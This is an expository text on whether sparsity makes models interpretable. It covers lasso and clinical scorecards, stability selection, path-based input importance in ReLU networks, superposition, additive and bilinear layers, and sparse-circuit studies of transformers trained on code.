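The usual measure of how well such a score separates patients is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random patient who has a seizure scores higher than a random patient who does not. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*, a test on 2,111 patients, the AUC was 0.804 and the average calibration error was 4.0%. In the same test, keeping the risk of missing a seizure below 5% required one hour of monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one point and 24 hours for the rest.

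RiskSLIM is slow when there are many correlated inputs. On credit data from FICO, it could not finish within 15 minutes for any model with more than one input. The FasterRisk algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes minutes. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, then swaps inputs to find alternatives that fit almost as well. It then tries a range of multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding that worsens the fit least. FasterRisk does not certify that its result is the best possible, but it searches a larger set of models than RiskSLIM because the multiplier can take many values. Its scorecards were more accurate than RiskSLIM's in tests.

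### Shrunken weights and lost accuracy

The lasso's penalty removes some weights and shrinks the rest. In the example with λ = 0.5, the weight of 3.0 shrinks by a sixth and the weight of −1.2 by more than two fifths, so the ratio of their sizes rises from 2.5 to about 3.6. Someone reading the lasso model learns correctly how its score responds to each input, but gets a poor estimate of how the inputs are related to the target.

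Refitting the model with only the surviving inputs and no penalty restores the weights of 3.0 and −1.2. However, refitted weights can be too large in magnitude. If an input survived partly because it looked useful by chance in this sample, refitting on the same sample includes that chance effect in its weight without shrinking it.

Leaving out inputs can also make predictions worse. We would have to test a fuller model on the same patients to know how much accuracy the seizure score, with its AUC of 0.804, lost by being limited to six findings. *Prediction of individuals at high risk of chronic kidney disease* compared a fuller and a smaller model in patients taking lithium for bipolar disorder. The researchers gave the lasso 44 facts known before treatment, and it kept 14 terms. They then fitted a model with only three inputs. In the development data, the fuller model had an AUC of 0.868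 and the smaller one 0.852. In a second database, the fuller model scored 0.879 and the smaller one 0.888, a difference well within the margin of error, so the 11 extra terms brought no visible benefit for new patients.

*The Neural LASSO* (Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2017) is mainly about networks with hidden layers, but it also compares ordinary linear classifiers with lasso versions. It counts the inputs that have a substantial influence, which in a linear model means those with a weight at least a tenth as large as the largest.

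| Task | AUC without penalty | Inputs that matter | AUC with lasso | Inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.904 | 13 | 0.905 | 10 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.809 | 29 | 0.807 | 23 |
| Newsgroup of an article | 0.891 | 1,789 | 0.798 | 38 |

The first two rows show almost no loss, but those models also became only slightly sparser. In the third task, telling articles in a newsgroup about atheism from articles in one about Christianity, going from 1,789 words to 38 lowered the AUC by 0.093. Such a drop is to be expected with text, because thousands of words each give a little information and most articles contain few of the 38. Ross and colleagues report only one penalty strength for each task, so their results don't show whether 300 words would have been nearly as good as 1,789.

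The kidney model probably lost so little because a few medical measurements carried most of the information. More recent work on medical scores is consistent with this. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) introduces GroupFasterRisk, a successor to FasterRisk, and reports that its scores predict deaths in intensive care as well as black-box models do. One of these scores is sparse in its inputs, with 15 variables, but it divides each variable into ranges and gives each range its own points, so there are many more than 15 numbers to read. The ranges also let the risk rise, fall or level off as a measurement increases, which a single weight per variable could not do. Some of the score's accuracy probably comes from this flexibility.

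### Zeros that could have fallen elsewhere

Two scorecards from Liu and colleagues show that we may learn little about the world from a zero coefficient. Both estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, and FasterRisk produced both from the same training data.

| Finding | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 | −5 |
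| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Oval shape | −2 | 0 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0 | 1 |

For a patient aged 50 whose lesion has a circumscribed margin and is not irregular, the first scorecard gives a risk of 6.0% if the lesion is oval and 10.6% if it isn't. The second gives 9.7% either way. Their AUCs on new cases were 0.853 and 0.859, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. The second scorecard does ignore oval shape, but if a doctor concluded from its zero weight that oval shape is unrelated to cancer, that conclusion would depend on which scorecard happened to be in use. Liu and colleagues see the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the scorecard that best fits their knowledge.

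Near-duplicate inputs make the choice even more arbitrary. In the earlier example of two rulers, three sets of weights predict equally well: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). Their absolute values add up to 2, 2 and 8, and their squares add up to 4, 2 and 34. Both penalties rule out (5, −3), the model that went badly wrong when a ruler broke. The squared penalty is smallest for (1, 1), but the lasso penalty is the same for (2, 0) and (1, 1), so with lasso, tiny differences between the readings determine where the weight goes.

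The sparser model is easier to read but depends entirely on one ruler. If the true length is 10 and the first ruler breaks and reads zero, the model with weights (2, 0) predicts 0 instead of 20, while the model with weights (1, 1) predicts 10. The elastic net combines the two penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated inputs together. This makes its zeros less arbitrary, but its models usually use more inputs.

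More data are not always enough for the lasso to find the right inputs. Tibshirani and Wasserman give conditions under which it almost certainly selects exactly those inputs as the sample grows. The relevant inputs must not predict any irrelevant one too well, and their true weights must be large enough to detect. They doubt that these conditions hold in practice.

### Fitting the model again on subsamples

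An analyst can check how much a selection depends on the sample by repeating it on resampled data. Tibshirani did this in his original lasso paper, using eight inputs to predict the level of a protein in the blood of men about to have prostate surgery. The lasso kept three inputs: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Choosing the best subset directly gave the same three. Tibshirani then refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of the fitted values excluded zero only for the weights on cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion.

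In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) select inputs by fitting the lasso to many random subsamples, each typically half the size of the dataset. The analyst counts how often each input gets a nonzero weight and keeps those whose frequency exceeds a cutoff (*High-dimensional regression in practice*, 2018). The cutoff can be set to limit the expected number of irrelevant inputs selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove that, with a randomised version of the lasso, the method can find the right inputs even where the ordinary lasso's conditions fail. A later variant splits the data into two halves each time and uses both. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) cites a comparison in which stability selection gave more consistent results than the lasso in most of the scenarios tested.

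Selection frequencies can mislead when inputs are near-duplicates. Suppose that in 100 subsamples the lasso keeps input A 97 times, B 52 times and C 48 times, and that B and C are so alike that it always keeps exactly one of them. Only A passes a 60% cutoff, even though all 100 models include B or C. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) addresses such clusters of similar inputs. Counting how often the lasso keeps at least one of the pair gives a frequency of 100%, which correctly shows that the information they share matters, regardless of which one is kept.

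An input can also be selected in nearly every subsample while its weight changes sign. *Neonatal tetanus in undocumented migrant families in Saudi Arabia* applied stability selection with an elastic net to predict which infants would become severely ill. Seven inputs had nonzero weights in 99% of the subsamples. Convulsions always raised the predicted risk, and higher birth weight always lowered it. But lockjaw raised the predicted risk in only 63% of the fits, male sex in 71% and a blood marker of inflammation in 78%. Judged by selection frequency alone, all seven inputs would look equally reliable, even though the direction of lockjaw's effect was largely uncertain.

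### Difficulties with the weights that remain

Sparsity does not remove suppressor variables. Take the heartbeat example again, with a variance of 1 for both the signal and the disturbance. If the lasso uses the average squared error in place of the sum, the weights (1, −1) become

w₁ = 1 − 2λ
w₂ = −1 + 3λ

for any λ up to one third. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.8 and −0.7. The second channel, which records only the disturbance, still looks almost as important as the first. A λ of one third does remove it, but the model then loses its means of cancelling the disturbance.

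Removing an input can also change the remaining weights, as in the flu-risk example. Suppose two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.75 with the target. A linear model fitted to both without a penalty gives each a weight of 0.5. If the analyst drops the second input and refits, the weight of the first rises to 0.75 because it now includes part of the second's contribution. A researcher who wants to know how the target changes with the first input while the second stays fixed needs the 0.5, which only the less sparse model gives.

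## How hidden layers, depth and width change the reading

In a one-layer model, each weight the lasso keeps is its input's influence on the score in every case. With a hidden layer, an input has several paths to the output. The weights along these paths sometimes still combine into one number that holds for every case, but usually they don't, mainly because of the function each hidden unit applies to its sum.

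### Path sums in a network without ReLU

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that add up what they receive and do nothing else:

h₁ = 2a + b
h₂ = a − b
y = h₁ − 2h₂

Input a reaches the output along two paths. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 2 × 1 = 2 through h₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 through h₂, so the total influence of a is 0. For b, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−2) = 2, so its total influence is 3. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives y = 3b, which confirms both totals. The network has six weights but computes the same function as a one-layer model with weights of 0 and 3.

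The same is true at any depth, because each layer of such a network multiplies the values it receives by a matrix (a table of weights), and the product of several matrices is a single matrix. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, explain to researchers who study small molecules in living tissue that a network with one linear hidden layer reduces to a linear regression whose weights are the product of the network's two weight matrices. Partial least squares, the standard method in that field, has the same structure and differs only in how it fits the weights.

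Depth alone therefore doesn't hide an input's influence, but you can't read it from any single weight. Both weights leaving a are nonzero, yet a has no influence. Making a network sparser can even increase an input's influence. Here, setting the weight from a to h₂ to zero raises the influence of a from 0 to 2.

### The same weights with ReLU

Now let each hidden unit apply ReLU to its sum:

y = ReLU(2a + b) − 2 ReLU(a − b)

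A unit is active when its sum is positive, and only an active unit passes on a small change in its inputs. The influence of a and b on the output therefore depends on which units are active.

| a | b | 2a + b | a − b | Output | Influence of a | Influence of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

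The path sums of 0 and 3 are correct only in the first row, where both units are active. In every other row, at least one path is closed, so its product drops out of the sum.

The effect of a on the output depends on b. When b is 2, the output rises by 2 for each unit increase in a between −1 and 2, and is flat outside that range. When b is −2, the output falls by 2 for each unit increase in a between −2 and 1. When b is 0, the output is 0 for every value of a.

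*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes software that calculates influence this way for networks of any depth. At each step along a path, the software multiplies by the weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function at its current value. The slope of ReLU is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. The slope of a sigmoid is never exactly zero, so sigmoid units never block a path completely, though they may transmit almost nothing.

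The summaries that Pizarroso and colleagues propose include the average influence of an input over a dataset. The average influence of a over the four rows of the table is 0, although a matters in two of them, so an analyst also needs to look at how much the influence varies. They also repeat a claim that all networks that predict precisely enough will have the same influences, however they were trained. The two rulers are a counterexample, because the second ruler had an influence of 0, 1 and −3 in the three models that predicted almost equally well.

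Even without data, the weights of a ReLU network set limits on each input's influence. Since each path is either open or closed, the influence of a must lie between −2, the sum of its negative path products, and 2, the sum of its positive ones. If all the path products of an input are positive, raising that input can never lower the output. In a large dense network, the positive and negative products usually both add up to large totals, so the limits are too wide to be useful.

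### Garson's and Olden's methods

Long before these calculations were routine, ecologists and other applied researchers wanted to rank the inputs of small networks. Two of their methods, published by G. David Garson in 1991 and by Julian Olden and Donald Jackson in 2002, use path products without accounting for which units are active.

For each hidden unit, Garson's method divides the size of each input's path product, ignoring the sign, by the total of these sizes for that unit. It then adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units. In the two-unit network, the products through h₁ have sizes 2 for a and 1 for b, so their shares are two thirds and one third. Both products through h₂ have size 2, so each input gets a half. Dividing the summed shares by the number of units gives an importance of 58% for a and 42% for b.

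Olden's method keeps the signs when it adds up the products, so its result is the path sum. It gives input a an importance of 0 and input b an importance of 3. The two methods therefore rank the inputs of the same network in opposite orders.

Another weakness of Garson's formula, in the form that Mendez and colleagues give, is that it ignores the output weights. All the products through one hidden unit contain the same output weight, so the division cancels it. A hidden unit with an output weight of 0.001 then counts as much as one with an output weight of 10. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, uses the same form.

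According to the guide to a package of neural network tools on CRAN, R's public software archive, Garson's method works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and it cannot give the direction of an input's effect. Olden's method gives the direction and allows more hidden layers, but its values cannot be compared between models.

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested Olden's method, Garson's and others on simulated data with known input importance. The rankings from Olden's method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's, which ecologists used most, scored lowest. *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (Fischer, 2015) used a new simulation to avoid what Fischer saw as flaws in such comparisons, and found Garson's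 method preferable in every sample.

The results probably depend on the kind of relationship in the simulated data. If an input always pushes the output in the same direction, a signed sum is a reasonable summary. But the network y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) computes the absolute value of a, and its path products are 1 and −1. These sum to zero, so Olden's method assigns no importance to a, even though the output depends only on a. Garson's method assigns all the importance to a. In the linear network at the start, where a had no influence, Olden's method is right and Garson's is wrong.

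Neither method uses the intercepts, which help determine whether a unit responds at all. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* includes a small example with two inputs and two hidden units. If its numbers list each unit's intercept first, as is usual in R, one hidden unit has an intercept of 13.12. With a sigmoid, that unit's output stays very close to 1 for inputs of ordinary size, so changing the inputs has almost no effect on it. Olden's method still counts the paths through that unit and rates the first input 4.4 times as important as the second. When both inputs are zero, the first input's actual influence is only about 1.2 times the second's.

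Path sums can work well when the hidden units stay in the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid. This may be why Mendez and colleagues found that Olden's method and ordinary partial least squares picked out similar molecules in their data. That agreement also suggests the hidden layer added little on those datasets. Song and Li (2019) write in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* that many methods of selecting inputs were built for very shallow networks and work badly or not at all on deeper ones.

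### How many paths a reader has to follow

A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, paths from each input to the output. With 100 inputs, it has 30,100 weights and 100 million paths. A computer can still quickly find each input's influence in any one case by multiplying matrices, but nobody can go through all the paths to see where that influence comes from.

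Suppose instead that each input and each hidden unit feeds only two units in the next layer. An input then reaches two units in the first hidden layer, at most four in the second and at most eight in the third. Each unit in the third layer has one connection to the output, so there are at most eight paths from the input to the output. A reader can list them, multiply the weights along each one and see which hidden units the input passes through. The limits on influence are also easy to calculate and more likely to be narrow. If an input has no path to the output, its influence is zero in every case, as with a zero weight in a one-layer model.

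Even with few paths, an input's influence can vary. In the two-unit example, each input has only two paths, but the influence of a can be 2, 0 or −2. In the network with eight paths, a path is open only when all three of its hidden units are active. The eight paths pass through up to 14 units, and 14 units have 16,384 possible combinations of active and inactive, though many of these may never occur.

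Whether those 14 units are active also depends on other inputs. If each unit receives only two values from the layer before, as many as 42 other inputs can affect which of the eight paths are open, compared with all 99 in the dense network. A reader of the sparse network therefore has far less to check, but still has to check inputs other than the one in question.

### Linear regions

As long as the same hidden units stay active, a ReLU network is exactly a linear model. The combinations of active units divide the possible inputs into regions, each with its own linear model. In the two-unit network, the lines 2a + b = 0 and a = b divide the plane into four regions, one for each row of the earlier table.

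Inside a region, a reader can use the influences like the weights of a one-layer model and work out how far they remain valid. At a = 1 and b = 2, the influence of a is 2. It stays at 2 until a falls to −1 or rises to 2, where a unit switches on or off. A lender could tell a loan applicant both the effect of changing an input and the range over which that effect holds.

The difficulty is the number of regions. With two inputs and one hidden layer of m units, there are at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, or 56 for 10 units and 5,051 for 100. With ten inputs and 100 units, the maximum is about 19 trillion. Most of these regions would contain no real cases, but a list of the linear models in the rest could still be far too long to read.

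Extra layers can create regions much faster than extra units in one layer. A standard example uses two hidden units to fold the range from 0 to 1 in half:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Passing the result through a second copy of the function makes the output rise and fall twice. After ten copies, which use 20 units in total, the graph has 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. A single hidden layer with 20 units could produce at most 21 pieces from one input.

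The ten-layer network has only 40 weights, each equal to 2, −4 or 1. Its path sum is (2 − 4)¹⁰ = 1,024, which has the wrong sign for half of the inputs between 0 and 1. Training rarely produces anything so extreme, but the example helps show why a network with few weights can still compute a complicated function, and why Barceló and colleagues could prove that some deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones.

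### Hidden units with several meanings

To explain how an input acts, a reader also needs to know what the hidden units on its paths represent. A single unit may represent several things at once. Suppose a layer has two units but has to pass on three properties of a text: whether it is about law, cooking or football. It can give each property its own pair of values:

| Property present | Value of unit 1 | Value of unit 2 |
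|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a property, the next layer multiplies the two values by that property's own pair, adds the results and applies ReLU. For a text about law, the sums for law, cooking and football are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the layer recovers only law. For a text about both law and cooking, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer recovers both properties at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only if the properties rarely occur together.

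Researchers call this superposition. In the example, a value of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean cooking or football, so a weight leading into that unit has no single meaning, even though every number is visible. The network is therefore not decomposable in Lipton's sense.

Wider layers allow more of this sharing. Treated as directions, the three pairs of values in the example are 120 degrees apart and interfere strongly. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Such a layer can therefore represent many more than 1,000 properties with little interference, as long as only a few are present at a time. A wider layer could also give more properties their own unit, but doubling the width of each of three hidden layers multiplies the number of paths by eight.

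Researchers disagree about how much superposition occurs in real networks. A well-known unit in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many took such units as evidence of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that interpretation in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that the mixed units in that model came mostly from flaws in its architecture and from weak tools for studying it. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret when the model uses later improvements to the architecture but keeps the same size and training data.

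Studies of language models give some support to this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own hidden units describe its computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to separate mixed hidden values into a longer list of values, most of them zero. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, concludes that short descriptions of hidden units can predict when the units will be active.

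Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. But a unit may still be active for unrelated reasons in different cases. One unit, for example, adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of the Gospel of John. The weights leading into this unit therefore serve at least two purposes, even though the weights leaving it have a clear meaning.

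Even if every unit had a clear meaning, a person would have a great many to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many hidden units each of 23 open language models needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person explaining one of the largest model's predictions therefore has far more units to examine, even though that model is sparser in relative terms.

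### One subnetwork for each input

Some designs avoid these problems by limiting what the hidden layers can do. An additive network gives each input its own subnetwork and adds up the results:

y = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + …

Each subnetwork can be deep and wide and still be readable, because it has only one input and a reader can plot its output as a curve. The curve shows the input's influence at every value, whatever the other inputs are, so nobody needs to read the weights. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) combines this design with sparsity, so that training keeps only a few curves. It reports accuracy comparable to that of other models. Its theoretical bound on error for new cases grows in proportion to the number of curves kept, but only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

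An additive network cannot represent interactions between inputs. In the two-unit ReLU example, raising a from 0 to 1 increases the output from 2 to 4 when b is 2, but lowers it from −4 to −6 when b is −2. An additive network has to predict the same change in both cases. If the two are equally common in the training data, its best prediction is no change.

A designer can add subnetworks for pairs of inputs, but 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, and the reader then has to interpret surfaces as well as curves. Correlated inputs also remain a problem. With the two rulers, training could split the effect of length between their curves in many ways that predict equally well.

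### Sparsity in the first layer only

A sparse-input network keeps its hidden layers dense but disconnects most inputs from them. Training has to remove all the weights leaving an input together, since a single remaining connection is enough for the input to affect the output. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, describes the penalty that Feng and Simon use for this. For the weights β leaving one input, it is proportional to

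(1 − α) × (sum of the absolute values of β) + α × √(sum of the squares of β)

where α is between 0 and 1. If an input has two weights, 3 and 4, the first sum is 7 and the square root is 5, so the penalty with α = 0.5 is 6. The square-root part treats the weights as a group and can reduce them all to zero at once, much as the lasso does with a single weight. The other part can also remove individual connections from the inputs that stay.

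A disconnected input cannot affect the output, just as an input with zero weight cannot in a one-layer model. The design also allows interactions between inputs, and the survey notes that these networks did better than comparable methods on data with complex interactions. But the penalty also shrinks useful weights. According to Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, training with a group penalty often keeps unimportant inputs to compensate. They instead use a concave penalty, which rises more slowly as the weights get larger and so shrinks the weights of important inputs less.

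Song and Li remove inputs step by step instead of using a penalty. They add artificial inputs unrelated to the target, train the network, and repeatedly delete the least important inputs. They use the number of artificial inputs left to estimate how many irrelevant real ones remain. In one test, only 64 of 784 inputs were relevant to the class. Their averages were the same in both classes, but they differed in how widely they varied. With all the inputs, the network misclassified 49.42% of new cases, hardly better than guessing. After the deletions it misclassified 0.47%, although it had kept on average only 23 of the 64 relevant inputs, along with about three irrelevant ones. A deleted input may therefore still be related to the class, as with the lasso.

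A sparse first layer doesn't show how the remaining inputs affect the output, because the later layers are as hard to read as before. Biologists have tried to make the first hidden layer meaningful by connecting each gene only to units that represent groups of genes known to work together. Raieli, Altahhan and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping the Forest*, note that an earlier network of this kind still needed an attribution method to interpret it. Their own version adds a learned importance score for each input. On artificial data, these scores separated relevant inputs from noise better than an attribution method applied to a set of decision trees. The score measures how strongly an input enters the network, but not the direction of its effect on the output.

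### A linear last layer

Another approach is to let the hidden layers compute new features and keep only the last step linear. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, do this with a sparse autoencoder and describe each new feature with a short rule, such as "aged 26 or under with at most 12 years of education". They call the result fully interpretable. It predicted which customers would leave a bank with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for logistic regression, and predicted incomes above $50,000 with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 81.5%.

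The rules describe the features only approximately. In the income model, the rule quoted above fits 73% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature. In the paper's worked example of a prediction for a 48-year-old, three of the nine features listed as active have rules that apply only to people aged 24, 22 or 21 and under. One of these features adds 1.384 to the score for a low income, more than most of the others. Its weight is exact, but anyone who relied on its rule would wrongly conclude that the model had treated the 48-year-old as a young part-time worker.

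### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers remove the switching between active and inactive units. As *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) explains, each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no further function. Using the two sums from the earlier example, a bilinear unit gives

y = (2a + b)(a − b) = 2a² − ab − b²

The expanded formula holds for every case, so there are no regions to identify. The influence of a still varies, but it is always 4a − b, which is 4 at (1, 0), 2 at (1, 2) and −2 at (−1, −2).

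For a layer with many inputs, the coefficients of the squares and products form a table called an interaction matrix, with one matrix for each output. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) simplifies these matrices by splitting them into eigenvectors. In the example, this rewrites the output as a difference of two squares:

y ≈ 2.08 × (0.99a − 0.16b)² − 1.08 × (0.16a + 0.99b)²

Each square depends on a single weighted sum, and the number in front of the square gives its strength and direction. In a large layer, a reader can focus on the few squares with the largest numbers. The paper also finds that some training choices, such as adding noise, make the weighted sums easier to interpret.

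The loss of accuracy from using bilinear layers seems small. According to the technical note, they performed at least as well as ReLU layers for their size in earlier experiments with language models, and only slightly worse than the best alternative. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) concludes that they can replace the usual layers with minimal loss. But the model has to be trained with bilinear layers, so they don't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

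Bilinear layers also become harder to read when they are stacked. Each output of one layer with 100 inputs contains up to 5,050 different squares and products of those inputs. With a second layer, each output can contain more than 4.4 million different products of four inputs. Researchers can still study each layer separately, but the influence of the original inputs is spread over several interaction matrices, and the reader again has to work out what the values between the layers mean.

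## Whether sparse connections make larger networks readable

When most of a network's connections are missing, each input has fewer paths to the output, so a reader has less to trace. Researchers have tried to use this in networks ranging from a digit classifier small enough to fit in a diagram to language models with tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A digit classifier with 539 weights

A small experiment with images of handwritten digits had mixed results. The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each and a score for each of the ten digits. It had 26,432 weights and classified more than 95% of test images correctly. The experimenters pruned it by deleting most of the weights, resetting the rest to their values from before training, and training again. The pruned network had 539 weights, about 2% of the original, and classified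 90.5% of the images correctly.

They drew its calculation as a graph with 963 points and 1,173 lines, and could learn little from it. Much of the graph belonged to the first layer, where the weights left after pruning connected single pixels to hidden units. But because the pixels form an image, a reader can also view the weights from all the pixels to one hidden unit as an image, with green for positive weights and red for negative ones. More weights don't make such an image harder to read, so the experimenters left the first layer dense and pruned only the two later layers.

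The second network kept about 95% of its original weights. Since 25,088 of these were in the first layer, the later layers had at most about 150. The network classified 93.5% of the images correctly, and the graph for each digit fitted into one clear diagram. It had more than 40 times as many weights as the first pruned network, but was more accurate and easier to follow. The experimenters could easily see how the rest of the network used the result from each dense picture, but they were less sure what the picture detected.

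The diagrams also revealed some exact facts, for example that the score for the digit 2 was the same for every image. The network answers "2" when the other nine scores are all lower than this constant, so it recognizes a 2 by ruling out the other digits.

The method worked badly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so even a single weight creates connections all over the graph. The experimenters pruned one such network until its largest layer had less than 0.5% of its weights left. Its accuracy was only 80%, and the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 points.

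### Training a language model with few connections

In the digit experiment, the network was trained with all its weights, and most of them were removed afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead made sparsity part of training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Python code.

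A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it holds a list of values called the residual stream. Each layer reads entries of this list, called channels, and adds its results to them. MLP layers consist of ordinary hidden units and process each token separately. Attention layers move information from one token to another. In a dense transformer, every hidden unit reads from and writes to every channel.

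After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and reduce the share they keep over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can come back, because the next step still updates it and may make it one of the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also make activations mildly sparse by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at many points in the network.

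They deliberately left one part dense, a table that gives, for every token, an amount to add to the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has more than four million entries, but they all have the same simple meaning. With this table, the sparse layers also don't need to store which tokens often follow each other. As with the pictures in the digit network, dense weights do little harm when they are easy to interpret.

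### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could do it. A node is a hidden unit, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

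The search gives each node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. When a switch is off, the node stays at its average value over the training data, so the node carries no information about the current input. The search stops at a fixed error, which corresponds to assigning the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller. They also ran the reverse test, fixing a circuit's nodes at their average values and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so those nodes were necessary for it.

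For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because it has more units and fewer connections per unit.

### The quote-closing circuit, step by step

The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in most detail closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

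In the first MLP layer, two hidden units respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

An attention layer later in the network brings the type to the end of the string. The layer computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the detecting unit supplies the key, the type unit supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant.

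As an invented example, suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for 20 other tokens. Multiplying the query by each key gives 5 for the quotation mark and 0 for the others. The layer raises e to the power of each product, which gives about 148 for the quotation mark and 1 for every other token, so the quotation mark's share of the total is 148/168, or 0.88. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and all other values are 0, the result is 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single one. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

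A reader learns almost as much about the influence of inputs from this circuit as from a small linear model, even though attention multiplies values together and the full model has thousands of hidden units. The opening quotation mark determines the answer, and the words inside the string hardly matter.

The description is still a simplification. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

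### A failure predicted from a circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat or two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues traced how a sparse model does this. An attention layer detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later attention layer predicts two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the text's length. The following invented cases use a threshold of 0.15.

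| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error in the complete model, then produced both. The model failed on long nested lists, and a stray bracket in a comment could make it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Correctly predicting how the whole model would behave on new kinds of text is stronger evidence than finding a small circuit alone.

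They explain a third circuit in less detail. It tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later one uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

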